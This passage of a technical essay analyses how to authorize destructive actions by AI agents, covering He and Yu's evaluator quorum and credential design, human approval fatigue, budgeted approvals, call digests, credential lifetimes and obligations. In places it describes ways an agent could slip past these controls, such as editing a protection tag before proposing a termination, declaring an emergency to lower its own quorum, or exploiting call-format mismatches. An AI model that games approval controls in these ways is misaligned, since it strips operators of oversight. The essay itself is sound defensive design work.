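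Another danger is that the agent may be able to influence what the trusted service finds. If the agent can edit server tags without approval, it could remove a protection tag and then propose the termination. The context snapshot would then be accurate but misleading. He and Yu's prototype covers destructive operations, changes to privileges and changes to production configuration, so it would stop this only if the company counts a tag as configuration. Every source the service reads from therefore needs as much protection as the servers themselves.

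The record doesn't show whether the policy itself is wrong. Version 12 in the example allows the termination of any unprotected server without traffic, and an idle standby meets that description. But because the record names the policy and its version, a company that discovers the mistake can correct the policy and search for other terminations made under version 12. This would be hard if the only evidence were an agent's account of its own reasoning.

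He and Yu accept both problems. They write that with stale or incomplete data a record may "faithfully encode the wrong basis for authorization", and that their system does not produce correct policy. In their earlier paper, *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, they assumed that the context contained everything needed to judge whether an action was correct and safe. The later design assumes only that the stored record corresponds to the change that the agent attempts, which is much more believable but supports a weaker conclusion.

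### Who may propose and who may approve

Identity returns as soon as two proposals conflict. In OpenKedge, the system underneath the Execution Identity, He and Yu rank a proposal $p$ by the actor $a$ who made it:

$$\mathrm{Priority}(p) = \alpha \cdot \mathrm{Authority}(a) + \beta \cdot \mathrm{Trust}(a)$$

Authority depends on the actor's role, trust is a score between 0 and 1 that reflects past performance, and the company chooses the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. One sample rule bars actors with the role "Agent" from updating an item that a human changed within the past hour, unless their trust score is at least 0.8. The role no longer gives an agent the power to act, but it still helps determine which agents prevail.

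Approval depends on identity even more directly. The evaluators sign their answers, and the system accepts signatures only from evaluators it recognises, some of which can veto a proposal. A lasting permission to approve terminations is effectively a standing role. The older scheme also depended on identity. *A Proof-Carrying Authorization System* (Bauer, Schneider and Felten, 2001) gives the example of a student who can open a web page of exam answers only because the university registrar has certified that she is taking the course. The paper uses this example even though it renamed Appel and Felten's idea from "authentication" to "authorization" because the idea was about granting access rather than establishing identity.

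He and Yu's design still relies on roles, but it moves them from the agents, which are numerous and unpredictable, to evaluators and a broker, which a company can choose carefully and watch closely. It also divides the roles, so an agent can propose a termination but not approve it, and an evaluator can approve one but not carry it out. These are sound reasons to prefer the design, and they are more accurate than the claim that identity has stopped mattering.

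### A checked path

He and Yu reply to these objections that they never promised correct decisions. Approval means that the record is good enough to authorize the action "under recorded inputs". The design "requires authority to come through a checked path", and they do not claim that it has complete knowledge of the world.

The reply is fair, but it weakens He and Yu's case against roles. They objected that a permitted action may still be unsafe, but so may one that has come through a checked path. The remaining difference is one of degree. A standing role lets the agent terminate batch-07 without anyone looking at it, whereas the checked path requires someone to look at its traffic, owner and known dependants first. That check is probably worth the trouble for an irreversible termination. He and Yu don't recommend the checked path for routine reads or other low-risk operations, where a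 narrow role would do.

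## How approval is given

In He and Yu's design, a single evaluator cannot authorize a termination unless the company's rules explicitly allow it. Accountants have long applied the same principle to payments, and Clark and Wilson (1987) argued for it as a basic rule of computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means splitting a transaction into steps and giving the steps to different people. In Clark and Wilson's example of a purchase, one employee authorizes the order, another records that the goods arrived, a third records the invoice, and a fourth authorizes payment. An employee who controlled all four steps could order from a fictitious company and pay it for nothing, but an employee who controls only one would have to conspire with others to do so.

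The split also catches honest mistakes, because the warehouse clerk, unlike the payment clerk, sees the goods. If the warehouse clerk just copied the quantity from the order form, none of the four people involved would have checked that anything arrived.

Fixed job titles don't always prevent people from approving their own work. Nash and Poland describe a commercial policy of dynamic separation of duty, in which what a person may do depends on what they have already done. Under such a policy, two clerks might both be allowed to enter and approve payments, as long as neither approves a payment they entered. A company that lets its agents review each other's proposals needs a similar rule.

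### The approval rule

Each evaluator receives the same Justification Proof and returns a signed answer: approve, reject or abstain. The answer identifies the exact record it refers to, and it may include objections or extra conditions. A program called the coordinator checks the signatures and applies a rule with three possible outcomes. If $N_+$ is the number of approvals and $N_-$ the number of rejections, the outcome is

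$$
\begin{cases}
\text{reject} & \text{if an evaluator with a veto rejects, or } N_- \ge r\\
\text{approve} & \text{if no evaluator with a veto rejects, } N_- < r \text{ and } N_+ \ge k\\
\text{escalate} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The quorum $k$ is the number of approvals a proposal needs, and the rejection threshold $r$ is the number of rejections that blocks it. No number of approvals can override $r$ rejections or a single veto. An abstention counts towards neither total, but it makes the quorum harder to reach. Escalation means the evaluators haven't reached a decision, so the agent gets no credential and the proposal needs further review, usually by a person.

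The prototype by He and Yu uses seven evaluators, in five classes, to decide whether to approve a change. Two evaluators check the company's policies, two check dependencies and the current state of the system, one assesses risk, one simulates the change's effects, and one asks a person whether to approve it. A low-risk change needs three approvals from at least two classes, and a high-risk change needs four from at least three. For protected resources, the dependency evaluators and the person can also veto the change.

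The formula counts approvals but ignores which evaluator classes they come from. If both policy evaluators and both dependency evaluators approved a high-risk change and everyone else abstained, the formula with $k = 4$ would approve it, while the deployed rule would still require an approval from a third class. He and Yu state the class requirement in their text, so only the notation is incomplete.

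### Three votes on batch-07

Terminating batch-07 is high risk, so it needs four approvals from three classes. The server has no protection tag, so nobody has a veto. He and Yu give no value for the rejection threshold, so the invented votes below use a threshold of two.

| Evaluator | First vote | Second vote | Third vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy 1** | approve | approve | approve |
| **Policy 2** | approve | approve | approve |
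| **Dependency 1** | approve | reject | approve |
| **Dependency 2** | approve | reject | abstain |
| **Risk** | reject | approve | abstain |
| **Simulation** | approve | approve | abstain |
| **Person** | abstain | abstain | abstain |
| **Approvals** | 5 from 3 classes | 4 from 3 classes | 3 from 2 classes |
| **Rejections** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Outcome** | approve | reject | escalate |

In the first vote, the risk evaluator objects that nobody can undo a termination. One rejection is below the threshold, so the proposal passes, but the objection stays on record for anyone who investigates later.

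In the second vote, the proposal gets the required four approvals from three classes but fails because both dependency evaluators find that another machine has started to rely on batch-07.

In the third case, one dependency evaluator abstains because its data are old, the simulator has no model of this server, and the risk evaluator can't classify it. There are no objections, but three approvals are too few. The same answers would have been enough for a low-risk change. If the coordinator asks an engineer and the engineer approves, a recount gives four approvals from three classes.

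The missing number is the rejection threshold, and it can change the outcome of a vote. A threshold of one would have led to rejection in the first vote. In the second, a threshold of three would have led to approval, and the agent would have terminated a server that two evaluators knew to be in use. A company that copies the published quorums still needs to choose a rejection threshold.

### Evaluators that share a source

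He and Yu want several kinds of evaluator because different kinds fail in different ways. A policy evaluator can apply the written rule perfectly and miss that the map of dependencies is out of date. A person may understand what the operation is for and overlook a malformed field. (They also tried the system with a single evaluator, which would have let through some faulty answers that the full rule stopped.)

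This only works if the evaluators' mistakes are independent. Suppose that a server is unsafe to terminate, and that the database all the evaluators consult wrongly shows it as safe with probability $c$. In that case they all approve. If the database is right, each evaluator still makes its own mistake with probability $q$. The probability that $n$ evaluators all wrongly approve is then

$$P_n = c + (1 - c)\,q^n$$

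As an illustration, if the evaluators' shared database is wrong 2% of the time ($c = 2\%$) and each evaluator independently errs 10% of the time when the database is right ($q = 10\%$), one evaluator wrongly approves 11.8% of the time. Four evaluators all wrongly approve 2.01% of the time, and twenty do so 2.00% of the time, because adding evaluators cannot bring the rate below the database's own error rate.

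If a standby isn't recorded in the dependency database, every evaluator that relies on that database will miss it. He and Yu acknowledge that evaluators with a common data source, model weakness or blind spot provide less protection than the same number of independent evaluators would.

He and Yu's design makes the problem hard to avoid. In the formal model, an evaluator's only input is the Justification Proof, so all seven evaluators judge the same snapshot of the facts. He and Yu write that a dependency checker "may see current state", which suggests that some evaluators use more than the proof, but the approval rule doesn't require this. It requires evaluators of different classes, which can include a policy evaluator and a risk evaluator relying on the same database.

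A better rule would have each evaluator list the sources it used, and would require the approvals for a termination to be based on at least two sources that don't copy from each other. For batch-07, the second source might be a year of traffic history, the configuration files of other machines, or the team that owns the server.

### What a human reviewer needs to see

The deployed rule does not require a person to approve a high-risk change, because the policy, dependency and risk evaluators can together supply four approvals from three classes. He and Yu regard human approval of every action as a bottleneck and mostly reserve human review for escalated cases. When a proposal reaches a person, their decision depends heavily on what the screen shows.

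Coding agents provide most of the evidence, because many of them ask the user for permission before they run a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports involving agents and file systems and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some reports involve both). The requests showed commands instead of their effects. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation, but approving it permits any code the script contains.

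A reviewer who sees only "TerminateInstance, batch-07" doesn't have enough information to approve or reject the request. The reviewer also needs to know that the termination is permanent, what the server has done over the past few months, where the autonomous system looked for anything that depends on the server, and what the credential would permit. If the proposal was escalated, the reviewer also needs to see who objected or abstained, and why.

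Most of this belongs in the Justification Proof, but few people will read a whole one several times a day, so someone other than the agent requesting approval should write a summary. The wording matters too. In the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), the requests describe the action without recommending approval.

### How carefully people review

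People stop paying close attention when they have to approve too many requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and auto mode is a setting in which a program, instead of the user, reviews the agent's actions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more worrying. During a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

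A developer published these figures to justify a change to its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than an engineer with a real database. Hasty testers also get through more requests, which may explain some of the decline. Still, even the 17% is so poor that only a very large correction would make it reassuring.

The same experiment suggests that the testers' mistakes were not independent of auto mode's. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, or about 5%, well below their overall rate of 13.6%. Perhaps those commands looked less dangerous. Letting the testers veto commands as well would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

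*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers independently of any vendor. Of the respondents, 64% said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, 61% said the same, so developers who are careful with code aren't reliably careful with actions. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review. The survey data is self-reported, and the sample isn't representative of developers in general.

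Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how heavily developers used agents. Training on the risks is therefore unlikely to stop developers from approving actions without close review by itself.

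Developers who inspect diffs, which show exactly what a change adds and removes, less often approved destructive commands and changes to production settings without scrutiny. The survey can't show that inspecting diffs caused the extra care, but the result fits with another of Anthropic's figures, that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents and only 3% of the individual permission requests. People may reject a plan for reasons of taste, but a plan also gives them something to disagree with.

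More requests can mean less scrutiny because reviewers have limited time. Suppose a company's agents propose 200 changes a day and a proper review takes five minutes. Reviewing them all would take 16 hours and 40 minutes, so a single reviewer will start to skim. If programs approve or reject 190 of them and leave ten for her, she needs only 50 minutes. If the programs escalate the right ones, a larger share of those ten will also have real problems, which gives her a reason to keep reading carefully.

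This supports He and Yu's decision to use people sparingly, but it doesn't support leaving them out of irreversible changes altogether, as the deployed quorum allows. Even Anthropic, which has reason to promote automated review, recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Approving a class of actions with a budget

Approving many actions at once also reduces the number of requests. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a signed permission that covers a class of actions up to a fixed total. For example, a company might let an agent spend up to $2,500 on certain supplies in a day without asking anyone about each purchase.

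Schrock's document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Drafts are not standards, and they expire after six months. Schrock submitted this one as an individual, and the IETF has not adopted it. The draft reports no independent implementation, and Schrock's own prototype lacks several features that the draft requires.

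A signed limit isn't enough to enforce a budget, because two copies of the agent could each spend the full $2,500. All of them must therefore use one shared account, which calculates

$$\text{remaining} = \text{total} - \text{consumed} - \text{reserved}$$

Before each purchase, the agent reserves the price from its budget. If the budget is $2,500 and the agent has spent $1,800 and reserved $400 for a purchase in progress, $300 remains, and the system rejects a new purchase of $500. The system counts the reserved money as spent just before the order goes out. If the connection then fails and nobody can tell whether the order arrived, the money still counts as spent, because returning it to the budget could let the agent pay twice.

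Such a permission shows that someone approved the class of actions, and Schrock's draft requires operators to say so instead of implying that a person reviewed each one. An optional feature splits the secret needed to use the permission into shares, so that using it takes, say, two of three. This protects the secret from theft, but it doesn't show that two people approved anything. A companion draft, Schrock's *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (2026), covers approval by several people and requires distinct approvers with distinct keys. Another, Schrock's *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (2026), ties an approver's signature to one exact action and is much closer to a single-action credential.

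A person who approves a class of actions doesn't check the current facts before each one. Someone who approves terminating "up to three unprotected servers without traffic" this morning has approved terminating batch-07 without hearing of it, even if it becomes a standby at noon. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* cites earlier research on the same weakness, that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context. Schrock requires systems to recheck any outside fact an action depends on before the action runs, but that helps only with facts someone thought to list.

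The budget also limits some kinds of damage much better than others. A $2,500 limit works for supplies because the worst loss is roughly $2,500, but a limit of three servers does little to limit the damage, since one of them may be the standby for the payment system. Approving each action separately avoids this problem, but it causes delays, and reviewers become less attentive as they handle more requests.

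It makes sense to approve low-stakes or easily reversed actions, such as restarting test servers, as a class, and irreversible ones individually. The two methods can also work together. A class approval could replace the vote for routine cases while the broker still issued a separate credential for each server, so that a hijacked agent could reach only one server at a time. But the company would then have to admit that each credential was issued under a general approval and that nobody judged the particular action.

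### Emergencies

Sometimes there is no time for four approvals. If batch-07 starts sending corrupted records to customers at three in the morning, an engineer may need to shut it down at once. The usual solution is break-glass access, named after the glass cover on a fire alarm. This is often an account with very broad permissions that staff use only in a crisis. Such an account lets the engineer stop the one server, but it also lets them delete everything else while they are tired and in a hurry.

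Under He and Yu's scheme, a company can change the approval requirements in an emergency, but not the rest of the procedure. The system still draws up a Justification Proof, the credential covers only the target, the record is complete, and someone must review the case afterwards. For batch-07, the company might accept two approvals instead of four, one of them from the engineer on duty. Emergency credentials in the prototype had a median lifetime of 120 seconds, compared with 300 for ordinary destructive actions.

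The prototype handled all 2,000 emergency requests in He and Yu's tests and limited each credential to the exact target. The requests were synthetic, so the result shows that the mechanism runs, but not that it would suit a real crisis. He and Yu don't say how far the quorum may fall in an emergency or who may declare one. The second omission is more serious, because an agent that could declare an emergency could lower the quorum for its own requests.

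The difficulty is worse if the emergency affects the approval system itself. If a network fault disables a company's servers and also cuts off the evaluators or the broker, nobody can obtain an emergency credential. Companies will probably keep a sealed administrator account outside the credential system for that case, and they should set an alarm on its use.

Schrock's draft covers the opposite emergency, in which someone has to stop the agents themselves. An authorized freeze blocks new actions, including any that have budget reserved but haven't yet been sent to the provider. It can't recall actions already sent. An automatic detector may have limited permission to impose a freeze, but lifting one always requires separate authorization.

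## What the credential permits: action, resources, time and obligations

Once the evaluators approve the termination of batch-07, the broker issues a credential that must stay within the boundary in the Justification Proof. He and Yu write the boundary in four parts:

$$B = (\mu, \rho, \tau, \Omega)$$

Here $\mu$ is the set of permitted actions, $\rho$ the set of resources, $\tau$ the interval during which the credential works, and $\Omega$ the set of obligations. The boundary for batch-07 has one action, one resource, a five-minute interval and one obligation, the absence of traffic. The "execution contract" in OpenKedge, He and Yu's earlier system, had only the first three parts, so it could limit an agent to one server for five minutes but couldn't make the termination depend on the traffic at 14:02.

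### Narrower but never wider

He and Yu require each part of the credential to be "no broader" than the same part of the boundary. In symbols, a credential with parts $\mu', \rho', \tau', \Omega'$ fits the boundary if

$$\mu' \subseteq \mu, \qquad \rho' \subseteq \rho, \qquad \tau' \subseteq \tau, \qquad \Omega' \supseteq \Omega$$

The last sign is reversed because an extra obligation restricts what the agent can do, while an extra action, server or minute expands it. A narrower credential therefore has the same obligations or more.

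Suppose the broker considers three credentials for batch-07, all of them for termination of that server only.

| Candidate | Interval | Obligations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 14:00 to 14:02 | No traffic, no new dependants | Issue |
| **B** | 14:03 to 14:06 | No traffic | Refuse |
| **C** | 14:00 to 14:02 | None | Refuse |

Candidate A fits because it has a shorter interval and an extra obligation. Candidate B lasts only three minutes, but one of those minutes falls after 14:05, so it doesn't fit. Candidate C also has a shorter interval, but it lacks an obligation and would let the agent terminate a busy server. It doesn't fit either, because every part has to fit separately.

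The broker would also have to refuse a credential that allows stopping batch-07 rather than terminating it, even though a stopped server can usually be restarted. The evaluators approved only termination, and the rule compares permissions regardless of how much harm they could do. This seems right, because a broker that substituted actions it rated as milder would be making a decision that belongs to the evaluators.

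A program needs exact rules for these comparisons. Coetzee (2026), in *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)*, supplies a set of them. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, like Schrock's. It describes tokens that an agent can narrow and pass to another agent, with these limits on the narrower token:

- A number may not exceed the original number.
- Text and true-or-false values must equal the original.
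- A list may contain only items from the original list.
- A group of values must satisfy the same rules item by item.

The rule for numbers works for a maximum but not for a minimum. If the original token permits terminating servers that have been idle for at least 30 days, a token with a minimum of one day has a smaller number but permits more. A designer would have to express the limit as a maximum instead, for example as the latest permitted date of last activity.

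Coetzee also handles omissions differently from He and Yu. In Coetzee's scheme, if a narrower token leaves out a limit, the limit still applies, because the checker evaluates the request against every token in the chain. Candidate C would still be subject to the traffic check. Both approaches are safe, but Coetzee's depends on the checker having the whole chain.

The resource part of the boundary should list particular servers rather than give a rule such as "every server tagged unused", because more servers may match the rule after the vote. Even a list limits only the resources named in a command. Terminating batch-07 may also delete its disk and will break any service that depends on it, so the evaluators have to consider those effects themselves.

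Some platforms can't enforce a boundary precisely. For instance, one permission may cover every server in a group. In such cases, He and Yu require the broker to check each command itself or refuse credentials for that kind of change.

### One kind of action or one exact call

"Terminate batch-07" leaves the agent few choices, but many other actions have parameters that matter. Suppose the evaluators approve increasing the number of servers behind a shop's checkout page from four to six. A credential to change the checkout configuration for five minutes would permit that increase, but also a reduction to zero. Permission to "run a command on batch-07" is even worse, because it is formally one action on one resource but allows almost anything.

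He and Yu define the Execution Identity by a "permitted action class", or kind of action. Their Justification Proof records the proposed change, so a broker could also check a request's parameters against it. In the 300 boundary tests they describe, the agent tried a different action, a different resource or an expired credential. They don't report trying the approved action on the approved resource with different parameters, although 4,500 of their 10,000 test requests were configuration changes.

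Coetzee's draft can bind a token to one exact call, which it identifies by the tool, the parameters and the target. The checkout change might look like this in JSON, a common text format for data:

`{"params":{"servers":6},"target":"checkout","tool":"SetServerCount"}`

The issuer computes a digest of this text and puts it in the token:

$$d = \text{SHA-256}(\text{label} \parallel 0 \parallel \text{text})$$

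SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a string of 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same result. The bars mean that the issuer joins the pieces end to end. The label is a fixed phrase that marks the digest as that of an agent's intended call, so it can't also serve as the digest of some other record. When the agent makes the call, the checker computes the digest of the actual call and refuses the call if the two digests differ. Changing 6 to 0 in the call would make them differ. The digest is optional in the token, but a checker that enforces exact calls must refuse a token without one.

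People can't read a digest, so the evaluators have to see the call itself. The issuer must then compute the digest from the same text the evaluators saw.

Real products sometimes take actions that their approvals don't cover. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories about faults, since fixed, in three agent products. In 12, an approval didn't cover what the product then did, even though nothing had changed in the meantime. This count doesn't show how common the fault is, because advisories record only the faults that somebody found and published.

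Santos-Grueiro's remedy is to require a grant that names the whole effect, including its target, operation and a digest. A standing "Allow Always" rule is still possible, because the approval service can derive a separate grant for each exact effect, provided the recorded rule covers the operation's full input.

The service that receives the call can also require a specific authorization. In *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, 2026), the service answers a sensitive request with a challenge. The agent's software takes the challenge to an authorization server, which obtains any approval the operation needs.

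The drawback of exact calls is that somebody must know every parameter before the vote. If a backup's name includes its creation time, for example, the name in the approved call will probably be wrong by the time the agent makes the call. A range, such as five to eight servers, is a reasonable compromise when any value in it would be acceptable. For an irreversible change, specifying every parameter exactly is usually worthwhile.

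Coetzee presents the digest as a defence against an attacker who takes over an agent mid-task, since the token does not authorize the attacker's action. However, an attacker who takes over the agent before it declares its action can make it declare the attacker's action instead. Coetzee leaves it to the company's policies to determine whether a declared action is wise, whereas He and Yu's design requires the evaluators to judge this.

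### When two calls count as the same

Two programs can write the same call in different ways. One may put the target before the parameters, or add a space, which changes the digest but not what the call does. A canonical form is a single agreed way to write each call, so the issuer and the checker compute the same digest.

Coetzee uses a published standard that fixes the order and spelling of JSON data, and then narrows it further. The checker must reject anything outside the permitted form instead of trying to repair it. Some of these rules look fussy, but each prevents two programs from reading the same text differently:

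- **No repeated fields.** If a call contains "servers" twice, with the values 6 and 0, one program may use the first value and another the last. The evaluators could then approve six servers and the target service could set zero.
- **No very large numbers.** Whole numbers may not exceed $2^{53} - 1$, because many programs round larger ones. An account number ending in 993 could turn into a different account number ending in 992.
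- **Amounts of money as text.** This avoids the rounding of fractions.

Coetzee thinks the scheme's most likely serious failure is a mismatch between the issuer's form and the checker's form, which would be "a full authorization bypass". Both sides must therefore run the same code for this step, and developers must test it against an independent version.

He and Yu's system translates requests into a standard form before the vote, so the evaluators see the result. This makes the translation compatible with Coetzee's strictness. Translating after the vote would be riskier, since nobody would review the result.

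Even with a fixed spelling, equivalent calls may not match. Coetzee's rules accept both "500" and "500.00" as amounts, but the two have different digests. The digests also differ if one call names the default region and another leaves it out. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and argues that each tool needs its own rules about which differences matter.

Such rules can fail in two ways. If equivalent calls get different identities, an agent that has already used its approval to pay "500" may be able to pay "500.00" as though it were a new action. Xu and colleagues call this evasion. If calls with different effects get the same identity, which they call a collision, approval of one also covers the other. For example, a rule that ignores capitalization would cause a collision on a system where "Backup" and "backup" are different files. To avoid both failures,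 the designer has to know which differences between calls change what the tool does. Xu and colleagues reject a call if its identity is ambiguous.

The rules were tested in CapLease, a system that limits how often an agent can use one approval. The test used 648 pairs of calls to 27 high-risk tools. The two calls had the same effect in half of the pairs and different effects in the other half. With the rules for each tool, the evasion rate fell from 13.9% to 0.9%, or from about 45 to about three of the 324 equivalent pairs. None of the pairs with different effects collided.

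This is a large improvement, but an attacker who finds one of the surviving pairs can use it every time, so the remaining 0.9% is not the probability that an attack will go unnoticed. Finding no collisions in 324 pairs does not rule out a true rate of almost 1%. Somebody also has to write and maintain the rules for each tool, which is manageable for 27 tools but much harder for a cloud provider's whole interface.

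Evasion does less damage when the system only checks a call against its credential. If the evaluators approved "500" and the agent sends "500.00", the checker refuses a harmless payment. Collisions are more dangerous in such a system because the checker would let the wrong call through.

### Choosing a lifetime

The credential has to last long enough for the command to arrive, but not so long that the facts behind the approval have changed. A company can measure how long agents take to send a command after they receive a credential. If 99% of commands arrive within 20 seconds, a lifetime of 30 seconds would cause few failures, and five minutes would be longer than necessary. If the lifetime is too short, each missed deadline leads to another request for approval, which adds to approval fatigue.

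The other limit depends on how quickly the facts change. As an illustration, suppose a server like batch-07 gets a new dependant at a random moment, on average once in 30 days. The probability that this happens within $t$ minutes is

$$1 - e^{-t/43{,}200}$$

This is about 0.012% for five minutes, 0.14% for an hour and 3.3% for a day. The relevant period starts with the context snapshot, not with the credential. The snapshot for batch-07 dates from 13:52, so a termination at 14:05 relies on facts that are 13 minutes old, which gives 0.030%. Taking a new snapshot at 14:00 would reduce this more than ending the credential at 14:02, which would only lower it to 0.023%.

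He and Yu give five minutes as a typical lifetime for destructive actions, without explaining the choice. Coetzee recommends a lifetime "on the order of seconds" for a token that authorizes one transaction. The draft also forbids any token to outlast the one it derives from. If the request doesn't specify a lifetime, the issuer may shorten the default to meet this limit. If an agent asks for a lifetime over the limit, the issuer must refuse rather than shorten it, so that the agent doesn't assume it has ten minutes when it has five.

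Short lifetimes also need accurate clocks. Checkers often accept a credential slightly before or after its validity period, in case their clock differs from the issuer's. With a tolerance of 30 seconds on each side, a five-minute credential works for six minutes on the checker's clock, but a ten-second credential works for 70 seconds, seven times as long as intended. Coetzee requires a limit on this tolerance but doesn't give a figure.

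The broker can solve this by subtracting the tolerance in advance. It would issue the credential for batch-07 from 14:00:30 to 14:04:30, and the checker's tolerance would then extend it only as far as the boundary. Using the same service to issue and check credentials also reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a service may run on several machines. He and Yu's broker, for example, ran as three copies in separate data-centre zones.

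### Slow operations and lasting effects

A time limit can apply to the start of an operation or to its end. He and Yu's broker checks the credential before it forwards the command, so the limit applies to the start. If the command goes out at 14:04:59, the cloud provider may still be shutting the server down at 14:06. This is harmless for a termination, which should finish once it has started.

A database migration, which moves data from one system to another, is more difficult. Suppose it takes 40 minutes and the credential lasts five. If the migration is a single command that the database carries out by itself, it will keep running for 35 minutes after the credential expires. If the agent has to send hundreds of commands, those sent after the fifth minute will fail and leave the data only partly moved. Saltzer and Schroeder described the same conflict for withdrawn file access, but here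 the user loses access because the credential expires.

A longer lifetime solves the problem but gives the agent more time to do something else. It is better to split the migration into steps that each leave the data usable, with a separate credential for each step. Where that isn't possible, the approval should state whether the time limit applies to the start or the end of the operation, and the evaluators should know how long it normally takes.

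Expiry doesn't undo anything either. If the agent terminates batch-07 at 14:02, the server is still gone at 14:05. The same is true of changes to permissions, which He and Yu's prototype also covers, but it's easier to miss there. A five-minute credential could let an agent add an account to the administrators' group. After five minutes the agent can't add another account, but the first one still has its new powers. If the evaluators meant the account to have them for only an hour, somebody or something has to remove them later, which is a separate action that the expired credential can't authorize.

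### Duties before, during and after the action

*The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) bases access decisions on three factors, which are authorizations, conditions and obligations. Authorizations test facts about the user and the object. Conditions test the surroundings, such as the time of day or the load on the system. Obligations require somebody to do something, and the paper's examples include accepting a licence before opening a website and watching advertisements while logged in.

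By this definition, "no traffic" is a fact about batch-07, not an obligation, since nobody has to do anything. Park and Sandhu would probably class it as an authorization, though He and Yu call it an obligation. The name matters little, since Park and Sandhu admit that their categories are "somewhat fuzzy", but the difference affects what the agent can do when a requirement isn't met. The agent can ask for a required backup if there is none, but if the server has traffic, it can only wait.

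Some obligations must be met before the action. Park and Sandhu describe each one by who must act, what they must do, and what they must act on. The person or program that must act need not be the one asking for access. In their example, a child who wants to join an online community needs a parent's agreement. For batch-07, the backup service might have to copy the disk before the agent may terminate the server. These obligations are the easiest to enforce because the broker can withhold permission until they are met.

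In Park and Sandhu's model, fulfilling every obligation is necessary for access, but other rules may still forbid the action. Similarly, under He and Yu's credential, a server being quiet is not enough to authorize terminating it.

Some conditions must hold throughout the action. A migration might require that the old database stay available until the new one is complete, so the system has to keep checking and stop the migration if the old database fails. If it checks every 30 seconds, a breach can last almost 30 seconds before the system detects it. Stopping safely also requires a plan for half-moved data. Terminating a server, by contrast, takes a single command, so there is little to check while it runs. *Specifying a Usage Control System*, a later paper on systems of this kind, identifies continuous control, obligations and simultaneous use as difficulties in specifying them.

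Some obligations fall due after the action. Suppose the evaluators approve the termination on the understanding that the agent will then check all other services within ten minutes. If the agent doesn't, the server is already gone and the broker has no permission left to withhold. Park and Sandhu exclude such duties from their core model because these duties can affect only later requests. In their example, a library subscriber must file a monthly report to keep the subscription.

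Refusing later requests is a weak sanction for an agent that terminates three servers a month, since it may not need another credential for ten days. It also punishes the wrong party, because the company needs the agent's work and the agent has nothing to lose. There are better ways to make sure that someone carries out such a duty:

- **Arrange it beforehand.** If an account should be an administrator for one hour, the broker can require a scheduled job that removes it, and refuse the promotion until that job exists. The later duty then becomes an obligation that the broker can check before the action.
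- **Give it to a trusted service.** A monitoring program can check the other services after ten minutes, whether or not the agent is still running. It should alert a person if the check fails or doesn't happen.
- **Postpone the irreversible part.** The agent could stop batch-07 today and terminate it a week later with a second credential, on condition that nobody has needed the server in between. The company pays for the disk for another week, but it might discover the forgotten standby in time.

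The last of these is the best choice for batch-07. It provides a chance to prevent damage instead of requiring a search for it afterwards, and terminating an idle server to save money is rarely urgent.

He and Yu's Execution Identity includes only "execution-time obligations", so the design must specify later duties elsewhere. One of these is to store a record of every action's outcome. He and Yu call missing evidence "an authorization failure". That label is correct if the storage fails just after the termination, but by then the server is gone. The broker should at least confirm that the storage is working before it sends the command.

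### When the evidence is missing

At 14:01 the broker queries the monitoring service for batch-07's traffic and gets no response, so it can't verify that the obligation is met. It should refuse the command, because the evaluators approved termination only for a server known to have no traffic.

A program can easily mishandle an obligation whose status is unknown. In Park and Sandhu's model, an obligation is either fulfilled or not, so the program should treat an unknown status as not fulfilled. The model also treats an empty list of obligations as fulfilled, which is sensible when an action has none. But if the program fails to load the list and continues with an empty one, it won't enforce any of the obligations. The broker therefore has to distinguish an empty list from one it couldn't read.

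The same mistake can occur with monitoring data. If the program that measures traffic has crashed, a chart may show zero, as it would for an idle server. The obligation should require a recent measurement of zero, for example one from the past ten seconds, rather than just the absence of recorded traffic.

Both newer designs refuse an action when evidence is missing. Santos-Grueiro accepts that this can block a legitimate action. Coetzee requires the checker to refuse if it can't tell whether someone has revoked a token, and to record whether a refusal came from a violation or an unavailable service. That distinction helps the people on duty, since a violation may be an attack and an unavailable service is probably a fault.

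He and Yu report no tests in which traffic appeared after approval or in which the monitoring service failed. Their results therefore support the first three parts of the boundary better than the fourth, the only part that would protect batch-07 if it became busy at 14:02.

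## Keeping the approved action and the executed action the same

Even with a precise credential, the approval to terminate batch-07 can lead to the wrong result in two ways. The system may do something the approval did not cover, such as terminating batch-08, or it may terminate batch-07 as approved, but after the server has started handling customer orders.

These failures need different checks. Comparing the command with the approval would catch the wrong server but not the busy one, because the command to terminate batch-07 is the same whether or not the server has traffic. Rechecking the traffic would catch the busy server, but it might allow the termination of batch-08 if that server were idle.

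Programmers call it a "time of check to time of use" failure when a fact changes after a program checks it but before it acts on it.

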